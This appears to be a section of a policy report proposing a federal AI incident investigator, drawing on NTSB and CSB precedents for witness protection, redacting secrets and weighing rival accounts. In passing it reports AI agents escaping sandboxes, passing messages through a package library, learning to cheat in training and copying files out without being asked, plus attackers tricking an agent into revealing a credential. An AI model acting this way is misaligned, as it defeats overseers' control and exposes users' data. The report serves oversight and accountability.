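| | CSB | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary interview | The witness may bring a representative only if the investigator agrees | The witness may bring one representative |
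| Testimony under subpoena | The witness has a right to a lawyer | The same right to one representative |
| What the representative may do | Object that a question is outside the investigation's scope or that the witness has a legal right not to answer | Support and advise the witness, but not add to the testimony or argue for the employer |
| A lawyer with several clients | Cannot represent several witnesses in voluntary interviews without the CSB's consent; the CSB can exclude a lawyer from testimony under subpoena if it has "concrete evidence" of obstruction | No specific ban, but investigators can remove a disruptive representative |

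The NTSB's rule is fairer to witnesses, who should not need an investigator's permission to bring a lawyer, and it leaves the choice of lawyer to them. If a company asks to send its own lawyer, the NTSB will probably refuse, according to JD Supra's *Preparing for NTSB Investigative Interviews*. But a nervous employee may still choose the lawyer the company recommends. The CSB can exclude that lawyer from testimony under subpoena, but the exclusion can be appealed, and an appeal suspends the subpoena, which can delay the testimony.

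### Canada's protected statements

Campbell testified that NTSB investigators must make clear to witnesses that their statements are public. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Transportation Accident Investigation and Safety Board Act* (1989), by contrast, makes both a statement to the board's investigators and the speaker's identity confidential. The board can use the statement as it considers necessary for safety, but nobody can use it against the speaker in legal or other proceedings, except in prosecutions for perjury, giving contradictory evidence, or offenses such as misleading or obstructing the board.

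The confidentiality has limits. Coroners can see the statements, and a court can order their disclosure if the needs of justice outweigh the protection. In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar test to a cockpit recording from a 2015 Air Canada landing accident in Halifax. Passengers had sued the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and others, and the manufacturer wanted the recording for its defense. The board, the airline and the pilots objected, but the Court allowed the recording's release.

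A Canadian witness therefore cannot be sure that a statement will stay secret. But the ban on using it against the witness applies regardless of how a judge views the public interest, and that protection matters more than secrecy to someone worried about prison or dismissal.

### Should witnesses get immunity?

The airline pilots' union told the House hearing that nearly 75% of aircraft accidents in the United States involved human error. Investigators need people to admit those errors, and the union had advised pilots to cooperate because the United States did not traditionally prosecute people who had acted in good faith. Filler wanted a law to stop prosecutors from using people's testimony to the NTSB against them unless they had lied.

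Guy Lewis, the US attorney for southern Florida, feared that immunity would lead to weeks or months of litigation over what prosecutors could use. He said prosecutors did not charge honest mistakes, but had to act when people lied to investigators or destroyed evidence. He also said witnesses in his district had not stopped talking, though he was not familiar with the Bellingham case. He acknowledged that in an earlier case against a cargo airline, his office had been able to see everything witnesses told the NTSB.

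His concern about litigation was reasonable. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because the trial judge had not ruled out that North's televised testimony had influenced the witnesses against him. Victims can lose evidence too. A family suing Olympic might have wanted the controller's statement more than any other document.

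On balance, limited immunity is worth granting. It should protect individuals but not the company. Victims would still have the logs and messages, and their lawyers could question the same employees in a lawsuit, although those employees might invoke the Fifth Amendment. At Bellingham, the controller gave the NTSB no statement, so protecting one would not have deprived the families of any evidence the NTSB had.

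### What AI staff stand to lose

Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI's staff may worry about prosecution even if they did nothing criminal. They could also lose a lot of money. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares earned over several years, and someone who leaves early usually loses the shares they haven't yet earned. Employees may even lose shares they have already earned. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

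A nondisclosure agreement does not excuse anyone from answering a subpoena, but it can discourage employees from volunteering information the investigator does not know to ask for. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns."

Few companies train frontier models, so a researcher known for talking may struggle to find similar work. A court can order an employer to rehire someone, but it can do little about a rival that quietly decides not to hire them. Contractors are even easier to punish, because the developer can let their contracts expire.

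Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak can easily tell who is right.

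### Internal inquiries and legal privilege

After an incident, a company may ask its lawyers to interview the staff. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that what employees tell a company's lawyers to help it obtain legal advice can be privileged, meaning the company can keep it confidential. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so even if an investigator cannot obtain the lawyers' notes, they can ask an engineer the same questions.

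When a company's lawyers interview an engineer, the privilege belongs to the company, so it can later give the interview notes to prosecutors even if the engineer objects. The lawyers' questions may also influence what the engineer remembers, particularly if the lawyers already have a theory about the cause. An outside investigator should therefore try to interview the most important witnesses before the company does.

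The NTSB makes parties share the findings of their internal reviews, even privileged ones, and then decides whether it needs to publish them. Companies have good reason to resist such a rule, because in most American courts, voluntarily sharing privileged material with one outsider waives the privilege against everyone else. Congress lets banks show privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege in other disputes. It should give AI developers the same protection when they share documents with the proposed investigator.

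### Gaps in whistleblower law

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing safety risks. The bill's digest, on CalMatters, describes an anonymous channel inside large developers for reporting violations of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees who win a lawsuit over a breach of these protections can recover their legal fees.

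The law has some practical strengths. It requires companies to send monthly updates to employees who use the internal channel and quarterly summaries to officers and directors (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Luskin praises the secure channel but argues that the law falls short overall (*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). Late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

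Suppose an engineer who maintained OpenAI's package library had noticed agents using it as a message board in May. The engineer might not have been a covered employee, and the danger might not have seemed catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a harmless escape may break no law. A contractor in the same job would probably have had even less protection. A law written for whistleblowers may also not protect an ordinary witness, because answering an investigator's questions is different from reporting a danger.

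Federal law has not filled these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would protect contractors as well as employees. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wanted Congress to expand the proposals before it. In a letter to Senate leaders the next month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer and still listed whistleblower protection among the measures Congress should consider. A Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If the final version overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them, staff could end up with less protection than they have now.

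### Rules for interviews

The investigator should choose the witnesses, whom it can find through on-call schedules, access records and staff messages. It should include junior employees and contractors as well as the managers the company puts forward. It should hold interviews in private and away from the office. It should also interview more people than it needs to, so that a manager cannot easily work out who revealed an awkward fact.

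Each witness should have the right to bring one representative, who must not also represent the company or another witness. The investigator should offer a list of independent lawyers and pay for one if the witness wants one. Paying for a lawyer would cost little compared with a long dispute over a subpoena.

Investigators should hold the first interview within days and let people describe events in their own words before seeing the logs. They can then show people the records and ask about any differences. Someone who misremembers a time by an hour is not necessarily lying, and the reason for the mistake may be useful. At San Bruno, recorded phone calls corrected the impression left by one operator's interview.

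Staff statements should receive Canadian-style protection. The investigator should keep the speaker's name confidential, and prosecutors, plaintiffs and the employer should not be able to use the statement against the speaker, except in a case about lying to or obstructing the investigator. If a witness still invokes the Fifth Amendment, the investigator should be able to request formal use immunity, and the Justice Department should have to answer within 14 days.

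The law should void any contract that restricts what staff can tell the investigator. It should also forbid a developer from canceling someone's shares or excluding them from a share sale because they cooperated. If the developer dismisses a witness or ends a contractor's work within two years of an interview, it should have to prove that it would have done so anyway. The burden of proof should fall on the developer because it holds the personnel records, and it could still dismiss an employee who had committed serious misconduct.

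Some people will still be afraid to come forward under their own names. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, worried about employees who "don't feel safe to speak to us" during a parallel criminal investigation, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing isn't fully cooperating in investigation of Alaska Airlines fuselage blowout* (2024). She told the Senate Commerce Committee that she had received an anonymous whistleblower report. The proposed investigator should also accept anonymous tips and use them to decide which records to demand and whom to interview.

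Safety interviews should normally come before criminal ones, because other developers may be running sandboxes with the same weakness. Prosecutors who suspect a deliberate crime should be able to delay safety interviews of named suspects for up to 30 days while they seal a dated copy of the evidence they already have. They could later use that copy to prove their case did not come from a protected statement. Interviews with everyone else should continue, and so should the technical work, since investigators and prosecutors would not have to share a single piece of evidence like the Bellingham pipe.

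## How can the findings be published without exposing lab secrets?

An investigator that can subpoena logs, run a developer's models and question its staff will learn many of the developer's secrets. The developer will want to keep some of them out of the published findings. Sometimes it will have a good reason, such as an unfixed security flaw, but it may also want to hide an embarrassing mistake. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public from METR's report. The proposed investigator needs a fairer way to settle these disputes.

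### What needs to stay secret

| Secret | Harm from publishing it | What the public report can contain instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone could run the model without the developer's safeguards | How the model behaved when investigators ran it |
| Training methods | Competitors could copy them | A general description of what the training rewarded |
| Unfixed software flaws | Attackers could use them | The type of flaw, with details after the repair |
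| Personal data | Strangers could identify or impersonate users and staff | Job titles and invented labels |
| State secrets | Foreign governments could learn about military or intelligence work | A statement that a classified version exists |

Publishing a model's weights would do the most harm, because nobody could undo it. Readers would lose almost nothing if the report left them out, since the weights alone do not explain a model's behavior. Software flaws usually need to stay secret only until the companies that use the software have fixed them.

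State secrets are harder to plan for because the government decides what they are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government has not published the order or stated its legal basis, according to *The Law of Stop*. An investigator could face similar secrecy if an AI agent escaped during a test for a government agency.

An investigator could explain much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack without revealing any of these secrets, because the agents' shared login, the impossible ExploitGym tasks and the decision to continue after an alarm are already public.

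Causes in training are harder to publish without exposing secrets. Suppose investigators conclude that an agent learned to cheat because of one scoring rule. They could report that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks dishonestly, and leave out the formula and the data. Readers would understand the cause but could not check it. The investigators could also give other developers a test that brings out the behavior, so that they could check their own models without learning how the first company had trained its model.

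### American disclosure law

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets and other confidential business information, unless another law authorizes it. An employee who breaks this rule can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired. The law creating the investigator therefore has to state clearly what its staff may publish.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, but it exempts confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm, a test the Supreme Court rejected in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A frontier developer keeps nearly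 everything about its training private, so a journalist who requested the investigator's files would probably receive little about the training, and the public would depend on what the investigator chose to publish.

Under the law that created the CSB, the board's records are public unless a company shows that disclosing them would probably substantially harm its competitive position. Data about the chemical release itself can never be kept secret. An AI law should have an equivalent rule, so that a developer cannot claim secrecy for what an agent did, whom it affected, when staff noticed or which safeguards failed.

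Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB can even publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. It can skip those steps if the delay would be dangerous. In 2024 Congress applied the same rule to other confidential business information, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*.

This power would need clearer wording for AI. The NTSB may disclose such information "only in a way designed to preserve its confidentiality", which is hard to reconcile with telling the public. The phrase "health and safety" might also not cover an incident in which an agent stole data without injuring anyone. The proposed investigator should be able to publish a secret if people need it to protect themselves or their computer systems from a similar incident.

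### Cockpit recordings and agents' reasoning

Developers are especially reluctant to publish raw chains of thought, partly because competitors could train their own models on them. The NTSB has a useful rule for cockpit voice recordings, which are sensitive because of the crew's privacy. It is barred from releasing the recording to the public, but it must publish any part of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. It does this at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of the other factual reports.

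People who sue after a crash generally cannot obtain the unpublished parts of the transcript, under the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*. A judge can make an exception if someone needs them for a fair trial, but must then issue an order limiting their use.

The proposed investigator should quote the reasoning that supports each finding word for word, with enough context to understand it, and keep the rest of the transcripts private. It should also decide how many excerpts it needs, rather than letting the company set the limit, as OpenAI did. Similarly, the NTSB, not the airline, decides which parts of a cockpit transcript are relevant.

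A hundred excerpts of 50 words each come to 5,000 words, or about one word in 390,000 in a collection of 1.95 billion words. A competitor could learn little by training a model on that much text. But a single sentence could still give away a training method, so the developer should be able to object to particular words.

### Bayer and the port-security law

On August 28, 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two employees. About 80 feet away, another tank held almost seven tons of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The explosion threw metal near the second tank but did not release the chemical. Bayer was the last company in the United States to store it in large quantities, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked about alternatives.

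In February 2009 the CSB told Bayer that it planned to present its preliminary findings at a public meeting. Bayer then claimed that about 2,000 pages it had already supplied contained "sensitive security information" under the Maritime Transportation Security Act, a port-security law that covered the plant because it stood on a river. The board canceled the meeting, scheduled for March 19, while it assessed the claim, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*.

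A House subcommittee questioned the company that April. In his written testimony, *Statement of William B. Buckner*, Bayer CropScience's chief executive said the company had legitimate security concerns. But he admitted that it had also sought secrecy to "limit negative publicity," avoid pressure to store less of the chemical, and prevent a public debate.

*Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, contains further evidence of this motive. In an internal document from January 2009, the only specific reason Bayer's staff gave for confidentiality was that the CSB might use the information to recommend that Bayer reduce or eliminate its stockpile. A lawyer for the company later told OSHA to be "liberal" in looking for sensitive information and to strike out any reference to equipment, piping or documents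 involving methyl isocyanate or chlorine. At the hearing, a Coast Guard admiral said this instruction did not seem to fit any of the law's 16 categories.

Most of the labels were wrong even by Bayer's own account. Buckner testified that the company had sent the documents to outside lawyers, who concluded that only 12% qualified. The Coast Guard, which helped administer the law, had not reviewed them.

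The rules encouraged companies to mark too many documents as sensitive. Companies applied the labels themselves and could be penalized for not marking a sensitive document, but the subcommittee's chairman said there was no penalty for marking too many. The CSB's chairman, John Bresland, feared that he and his investigators could lose their jobs if they disclosed something that did qualify as sensitive. The CSB had only 37 people, and the investigators working on Bayer had to pause their work on a fatal sugar refinery explosion in Georgia.

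The Coast Guard reviewed the presentation the CSB had prepared for its rescheduled meeting. It asked the board to withhold only the time of day at which methyl isocyanate moved within the plant. The board could therefore tell the public how the explosion had happened, leaving very little out.

In Bayer's defense, the CSB had received the information, and Bayer had not asked it to cancel the meeting. The tank was also a plausible target for terrorists. Buckner argued that security rules would have prevented the company from fully defending its safety measures in public. An AI developer could face the same problem if a report criticized its training methods. The developer should be able to reply in full in a confidential version of the report, and the public version should at least include its disagreement.

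Congress changed the port-security law that October. Companies and agencies can no longer use the label to hide violations or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of information that does not need protection, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2010). These limits are sensible, but Congress set no penalty for breaking them.

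The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) eventually published the causes, including that workers had bypassed critical safety devices. Its final report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), includes about 20 pages of analysis of the blast shield around the methyl isocyanate tank. Bayer's lawyer had wanted OSHA to remove references to such equipment. The report also reprints Bayer's announcement that it would store less of the chemical.

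### Deciding what to remove

Bayer labeled thousands of pages, most of which the CSB had no plans to publish. It would be quicker to consider only the passages that the investigator wants to use. The investigator should send the developer the factual parts of its draft, and the developer should mark the words it wants to remove. For each claim, it should have to:

- identify the type of secret;
- explain who could use the information and what harm they could do;
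- say when the information will no longer need protection;
- suggest other wording that would avoid the harm.

A senior employee of the developer should sign any claim that information is confidential. The developer could have five working days to respond to urgent findings and 15 days to respond to a full report. The longer deadline has a precedent in the U.S. Code, which gives companies 15 days to comment before the government discloses confidential information about deepwater ports.

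A neutral officer should then rule on the developer's claim within five working days. The officer needs to be neutral because the developer has an interest in removing too much, while investigators may care more about a complete report than about the company's losses. The officer could be an administrative judge who has a security clearance and technical advisers and works for neither the investigator nor an AI regulator. A claim should succeed only if publication would probably cause the serious harm the developer described and rewording the report would not prevent it. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit should not count as serious harm.

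The developer could appeal to a court, but only the disputed words would be withheld until the court ruled. Otherwise a company could hold up the whole report for years, much as Transocean and Exxon held up the CSB's subpoenas.

The developer should pay for the review of any claim the officer rejects, and a court should be able to fine it for a claim it knew was false. Investigators should be protected from prosecution and dismissal for publishing text the officer has cleared. These rules would correct the imbalance in the Bayer case, where the company risked little by hiding too much and the CSB's staff risked their jobs by publishing.

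Readers should be able to see where something is missing. METR did this well in its OpenAI report, with footnotes explaining particular removals and curly braces around paraphrased reasoning. One footnote explains that METR replaced part of an agent's name with "[big]". The proposed investigator should also give the length of each removal and the date its protection ends, and say whether the missing material supports or weakens a finding.

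There should be up to three versions of the report:

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Findings, recommendations and all the evidence that the officer has not agreed to remove |
| Confidential | The developer, relevant regulators and congressional committees | The public version plus training details, unfixed flaws and longer excerpts of reasoning |
| Classified | Officials with a security clearance who need it | The confidential version plus material that the government has classified |

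The conclusions should be the same in each version of the report. If the investigator has to withhold an entire finding, it should say so in the public version. A victim such as Hugging Face should also be able to see the confidential details it needs to secure its own systems.

The government could abuse the classified version, because the neutral officer would have no power to overrule its classification decisions. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but officials judge their own compliance. The investigator should give the classified version to the congressional intelligence committees and tell the public which agency classified the material.

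### Protecting the investigator's own systems

An investigator may be easier to attack than a developer. In March 2026, attackers stole a credential that METR used to run public AI models, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. A researcher had put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server, and a fault had silently disabled its login check. The attackers asked an AI agent on the server to reveal the credential. Over three weeks, they used computing credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing.

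In May, someone warned METR that attackers were targeting it. The attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. METR had meant to keep only less sensitive data there, but the database also held some transcripts from sensitive models. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed that part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained private data.

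METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity and restricts access to the top two. This helped in March, when attackers entered the server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive material. It helped less in May, when the sensitive transcripts were in the wrong database. METR has since moved its public applications onto separate infrastructure and tightened its rules on personal devices and servers.

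The proposed investigator should take these precautions from the start. It should also store each investigation's files separately, so that one stolen password cannot expose several developers' secrets, and delete its copies of confidential material when it no longer needs them.

An investigator's staff can take secrets with them when they change jobs. Someone who had studied Anthropic's training methods would be valuable to OpenAI. As worded, the Trade Secrets Act applies to people only while they work for the government, so the new law should impose a duty of confidentiality that continues after they leave. It should also bar staff who have seen a developer's training methods from working on training for a competitor for a year. Congress would have to write this limit into federal law, because California, where both companies are based, won't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.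 Outside experts should accept the same terms. The investigator should pay people who lose work because of the restriction, or it may struggle to recruit them.

### Does outside access make theft likelier?

Developers may object that any outside access makes theft more likely. Every extra account does give thieves another way in, and an investigator that worked with all the leading developers would be an especially attractive target. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months when both attacks happened, describes METR's access to internal models at four leading developers.

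But those four companies accepted the risk voluntarily, so they presumably considered it manageable. A few dozen investigators would add little to the many employees and contractors who already use a developer's systems. Investigators could answer most questions with copies of logs and messages. When they needed the model, they could use it under supervision on the developer's machines. Someone who stole the logs might learn some secrets but could not run the model.

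Refusing investigators access has security risks too. A human intruder might exploit the same weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents take over its package library. If investigators found such a weakness at one developer and warned the others, they could prevent thefts. Nobody has the data to show whether giving investigators access would prevent more thefts than it enabled. The security objection to access is strongest for weights and detailed training records, where a single leak could do lasting damage. Before requesting either, investigators should have to explain in writing why logs, transcripts and interviews are not enough.

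## How should an investigator decide between rival accounts?

An investigator may get every log it asked for and still face incompatible accounts from the company and one of its employees. It has to decide which account to believe, how sure it needs to be, and what to publish if it cannot tell which is right.

### What a finding is

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), an NTSB report sets out the facts, conditions and circumstances of an accident and its probable cause. The term is unrelated to the probable cause that police need for an arrest, and a finding of probable cause can leave part of what happened unexplained.

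In August 2016, gas exploded in an apartment building in Silver Spring, Maryland, and killed seven residents. The NTSB blamed a failed gas-pressure regulator with an unconnected vent line. It concluded that gas had built up in the meter room and "ignited from an unknown ignition source," according to WTOP's *Disconnected gas regulator, unknown ignition source caused deadly Flower Branch Apartments blast*. The board was unanimous, although the collapse and fire had destroyed much of the evidence and the gas company disputed the findings, as KSL's *Board faults utility's equipment in fatal 2016 explosion* reported. The unknown ignition source mattered little because many things can ignite a room full of gas.

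The CSB looks for the root causes of an accident, meaning the conditions that underlie it. An accident usually has several, so the board does not have to choose between a faulty gauge and a budget cut as the cause.

A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person broke a particular law. A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. Safety investigators do not punish anyone, so they can report a probable cause on evidence too weak for a conviction. They still need to be careful, because a wrong finding can lead a whole industry to fix the wrong thing.

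### Dissent and petitions to reopen

NTSB members who disagree with a finding can attach their own statements to the report. After a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, Deborah Hersman, then the NTSB's chairman, wrote separately that the pilots' fatigue had contributed to the crash, a finding her colleagues had declined to include.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allowed any person, company or agency involved in the accident to submit proposed findings. These are in the public file, so readers can also compare them with the report.

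After the NTSB adopts its findings, a party or another person with a direct interest can ask the board to change them, according to the version of the rules on CustomsMobile. The petitioner must present new evidence or show that the findings are wrong. A petitioner with new evidence must explain why it was not available earlier, and the board will not consider arguments it has already heard, according to FindLaw.

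JD Supra reports that the NTSB revised its findings and its probable cause for a 2018 Cessna crash in Indiana. It also quotes a regulation under which the NTSB "never officially closes an investigation." An AI investigator should adopt the same rule, because researchers may find better ways to test a preserved model after its report comes out.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out in a wooden building where the West Fertilizer Company stored ammonium nitrate fertilizer. The fertilizer exploded about 20 minutes after the first emergency calls. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) reports that 15 people died, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured.

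The CSB sent a team within a day. But the Texas fire marshal and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a federal law enforcement agency that investigates arson, had taken control of the site. In a letter to Senator Barbara Boxer a month later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2013) complained that these agencies had first excluded its investigators and then given them only limited access. To get that access, the board had to agree not to interview witnesses, which delayed its interviews by almost three weeks. When its first witness arrived, four armed agents took him away for about four hours.

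The letter also accuses ATF of measuring the crater, refusing to let others measure it, and then digging it up. This is one side's account, but the CSB's final report, which is much calmer in tone, also describes limited access and delays to tests and interviews.

ATF and the fire marshal told the CSB that because this was a criminal investigation, there could be only one version of events and one report. That is a bad principle for a disputed incident, because an agency that controls both the evidence and the only report is unlikely to have its mistakes corrected. ATF concluded, partly from a seismic record, that there had been two explosions. The CSB asked government seismologists about the record and learned that a system error had occurred and the station had recorded only one event.

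### The arson ruling

In May 2013 the state fire marshal announced that the cause of the fire was "undetermined." Insurance Journal's *Cause of Texas Fertilizer Fire ‘Undetermined,’ Authorities Say* (2013) lists this as one of four official categories, along with natural, accidental and incendiary (deliberate). Investigators had narrowed the possibilities to an electrical fault, a golf cart battery or arson. Austin Chronicle's *Cause of West Explosion Undetermined* (2013) reported that they could not rule out the golf cart because they had not recovered all its pieces. Announcing the uncertainty this way was helpful because readers could see which evidence was missing.

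The CSB was less careful at first, writing in its letter to Boxer that all indications pointed to an industrial accident. By January 2016 it had become more cautious, and its final report left open the same three possible causes of the fire.

Less than four months later, on May 11, 2016, state and federal officials announced that someone had set the fire, according to the Texas Tribune (2016). An ATF official later said that arson was "the only hypothesis we could not rule out" (Douglas and Allen, in *Explosion Victims Question Arson Ruling*). By then the investigation had cost more than $2 million and included over 400 interviews.

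Fire investigators call this reasoning "negative corpus." The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes a leading guide to fire investigation, advises against it because it produces hypotheses that nobody can test. Jordan Barab used this guidance to attack the ruling in *West Fertilizer ATF Headlines* (2017). He is a former deputy head of OSHA who once worked for the CSB, so he is hardly neutral, but other specialists agreed with him. Dennis Smith, an expert on negative corpus, told the Houston Chronicle that ATF should change its opinion (*Arson 'science.' (1)*, 2017).

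ATF replied that it had followed the association's guide and that "extensive testing" had confirmed its conclusion. This defense would be stronger if outsiders could examine the tests. But according to *ATF Doubles Down on Unscientific Finding of Arson* (Barab, 2023), ATF never issued a written report and never claimed to have direct evidence of arson. Ten years after the fire, ATF was still offering $50,000 for information leading to an arrest (ATF, 2023). The lack of an arrest does not show that the ruling was wrong, since many arsonists are never caught.

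Elimination is a reasonable way to narrow a list of possible causes. It can establish the cause only if the list is complete and the tests are reliable, which is hard to ensure after an explosion has scattered the evidence.

### Why the fire became a disaster

The CSB could explain a great deal without knowing how the fire began. The company kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins, near seeds and other combustible material, in a building with no sprinklers. Bystanders' photographs and videos showed white smoke, then thick black smoke, and then, five or six minutes before the explosion, lighter smoke and larger flames. The CSB inferred that soot and molten roofing had contaminated the pile while the fire was short of air. More air then got in, and the hotter fire heated the contaminated surface until it could detonate.

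Two similar buildings elsewhere in Texas had burned down without exploding. The smoke from those fires was cleaner, which fits the explanation.

The board was less certain about exactly where the detonation started. It described three possibilities and said the full mechanism "may never be known." But it could still recommend fireproof bins, sprinklers and better training for firefighters, which would help whether a faulty wire or a match starts the next fire.

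An AI investigator could often do the same. Even if it never learned why an agent first tried to leave its sandbox, it could establish which barriers failed and who had seen the warnings. But an agent's reason for escaping can matter more than the source of a spark, because an agent looking for a way out may find another one after the developer closes the first.

### An invented case

In an invented case, an engineer at a frontier developer reports that an agent copied files out of its sandbox to an outside server without being asked. The company says this was a planned test in which staff told the agent to move dummy files to another machine on the company's own network.

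Investigators can compare the two accounts using Bayes' rule. They begin with odds of 1 to 4 for the employee's account, a 20% chance that it is true. For each piece of evidence, they estimate how much more or less likely they would be to find it if the employee's account were true than if the other were, and multiply the odds by that ratio.

| Evidence | Effect on the odds | Odds for the employee's account | Probability |
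|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The company's network log shows a matching outbound transfer, 8 times likelier on the employee's account | Multiply by 8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The company produces a dated test plan, 5 times likelier on its own account | Divide by 5 | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| In reruns without the test instruction, the agent copies the files anyway, 6 times likelier on the employee's account | Multiply by 6 | 12 to 5 | 71% |

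The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. But someone who stopped after seeing the test plan would probably have sided with the company, and one who saw only the transfer would have sided with the employee.

### What the sums assume

The starting odds are a judgment. Ideally they would reflect how often similar complaints had proved true, but a new investigator would have no such record. If it started at even odds, the same evidence would give a probability of 91%.

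Multiplying the factors also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if a given account is true, finding one piece does not make another more likely. Suppose the company's firewall and monitoring tool both list the transfer but get their data from the same sensor. Counting them separately would raise the result to 95%, although investigators would have learned nothing new from the second.

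A forged log would cause more trouble. The factor of 8 comes from supposing that investigators would find a genuine record of the transfer 80% of the time if the employee were right and 10% of the time if the company were right. If there were also a 10% chance that somebody planted the record regardless of what happened, the factor would become (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.3, and the final probability would fall from 71% to 56%. If investigators decided that the log was worthless, the probability would fall to 23%.

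The company could also have forged the test plan by writing it after the complaint and backdating it. If so, investigators would have to discard it, and the probability would rise to at least 92%. They should check when the file first appeared on the company's servers and who received it. They should also ask the operator of the outside server for its record of the transfer. A match would make forgery much less likely, but it should not count as another factor of 8, because both records describe the same event.

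The most serious problem is that both accounts may be incomplete. The company may have planned a test, and the agent may have gone beyond it by sending real files to an outside server, much as Anthropic's Mythos went beyond the escape it was invited to attempt in April.

Suppose this mixed account starts out as likely as the employee's. The transfer and the reruns are equally likely under both, but the test plan is five times as likely under the mixed account. The final probabilities are then about 78% for the mixed account, 16% for the employee's and 6% for the company's. The earlier figure of 71% for the employee's account was correct only if the employee's and the company's accounts were the only possibilities.

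ATF's reasoning at West depended on a similar assumption. If an accident was originally nine times as likely as arson, and ATF's tests had a 10% chance of wrongly ruling out the real accidental cause, the probability of arson would be only about 53% even after ATF had eliminated every accidental cause. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how much elimination depends on the quality of the tests. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework partly to generate hypotheses about an incident's causes, so investigators could use it to look for explanations that neither side has proposed.

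Investigators should publish the evidence and the assumptions that matter most, but not a bare figure such as 71%, because readers would mistake it for a measurement. The calculation is mainly useful for deciding what to check next. Here it shows that investigators should authenticate the log and the test plan before paying for more reruns.

### Four verdicts

An incident can involve up to five kinds of dispute, and the investigator should give a separate verdict on each disputed claim. Similarly, in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial assistant, the firm reports high confidence that corrupted training data was involved, medium confidence about the path through its own system, and low confidence in what outsiders observed, because the model has since changed.

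| Verdict | When to use it | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The claim is at least about 90% likely, even without any one item that an interested party could have forged | The evidence and the best argument against it |
| Refuted | The claim is at most about 10% likely, by the same test | The evidence that contradicts it |
| Partly confirmed | The investigator can confirm some parts of an account but not others | A separate conclusion on each part |
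| Undetermined | Anything else | The missing evidence, who had it, and what it could have shown |

The 90% threshold is a choice. A civil court could find for the employee at 71%, but the investigator should use a stricter threshold because a public finding that a company lost control of its agent can do a lot of damage, and the investigator would lose credibility if three in ten of these findings were wrong.

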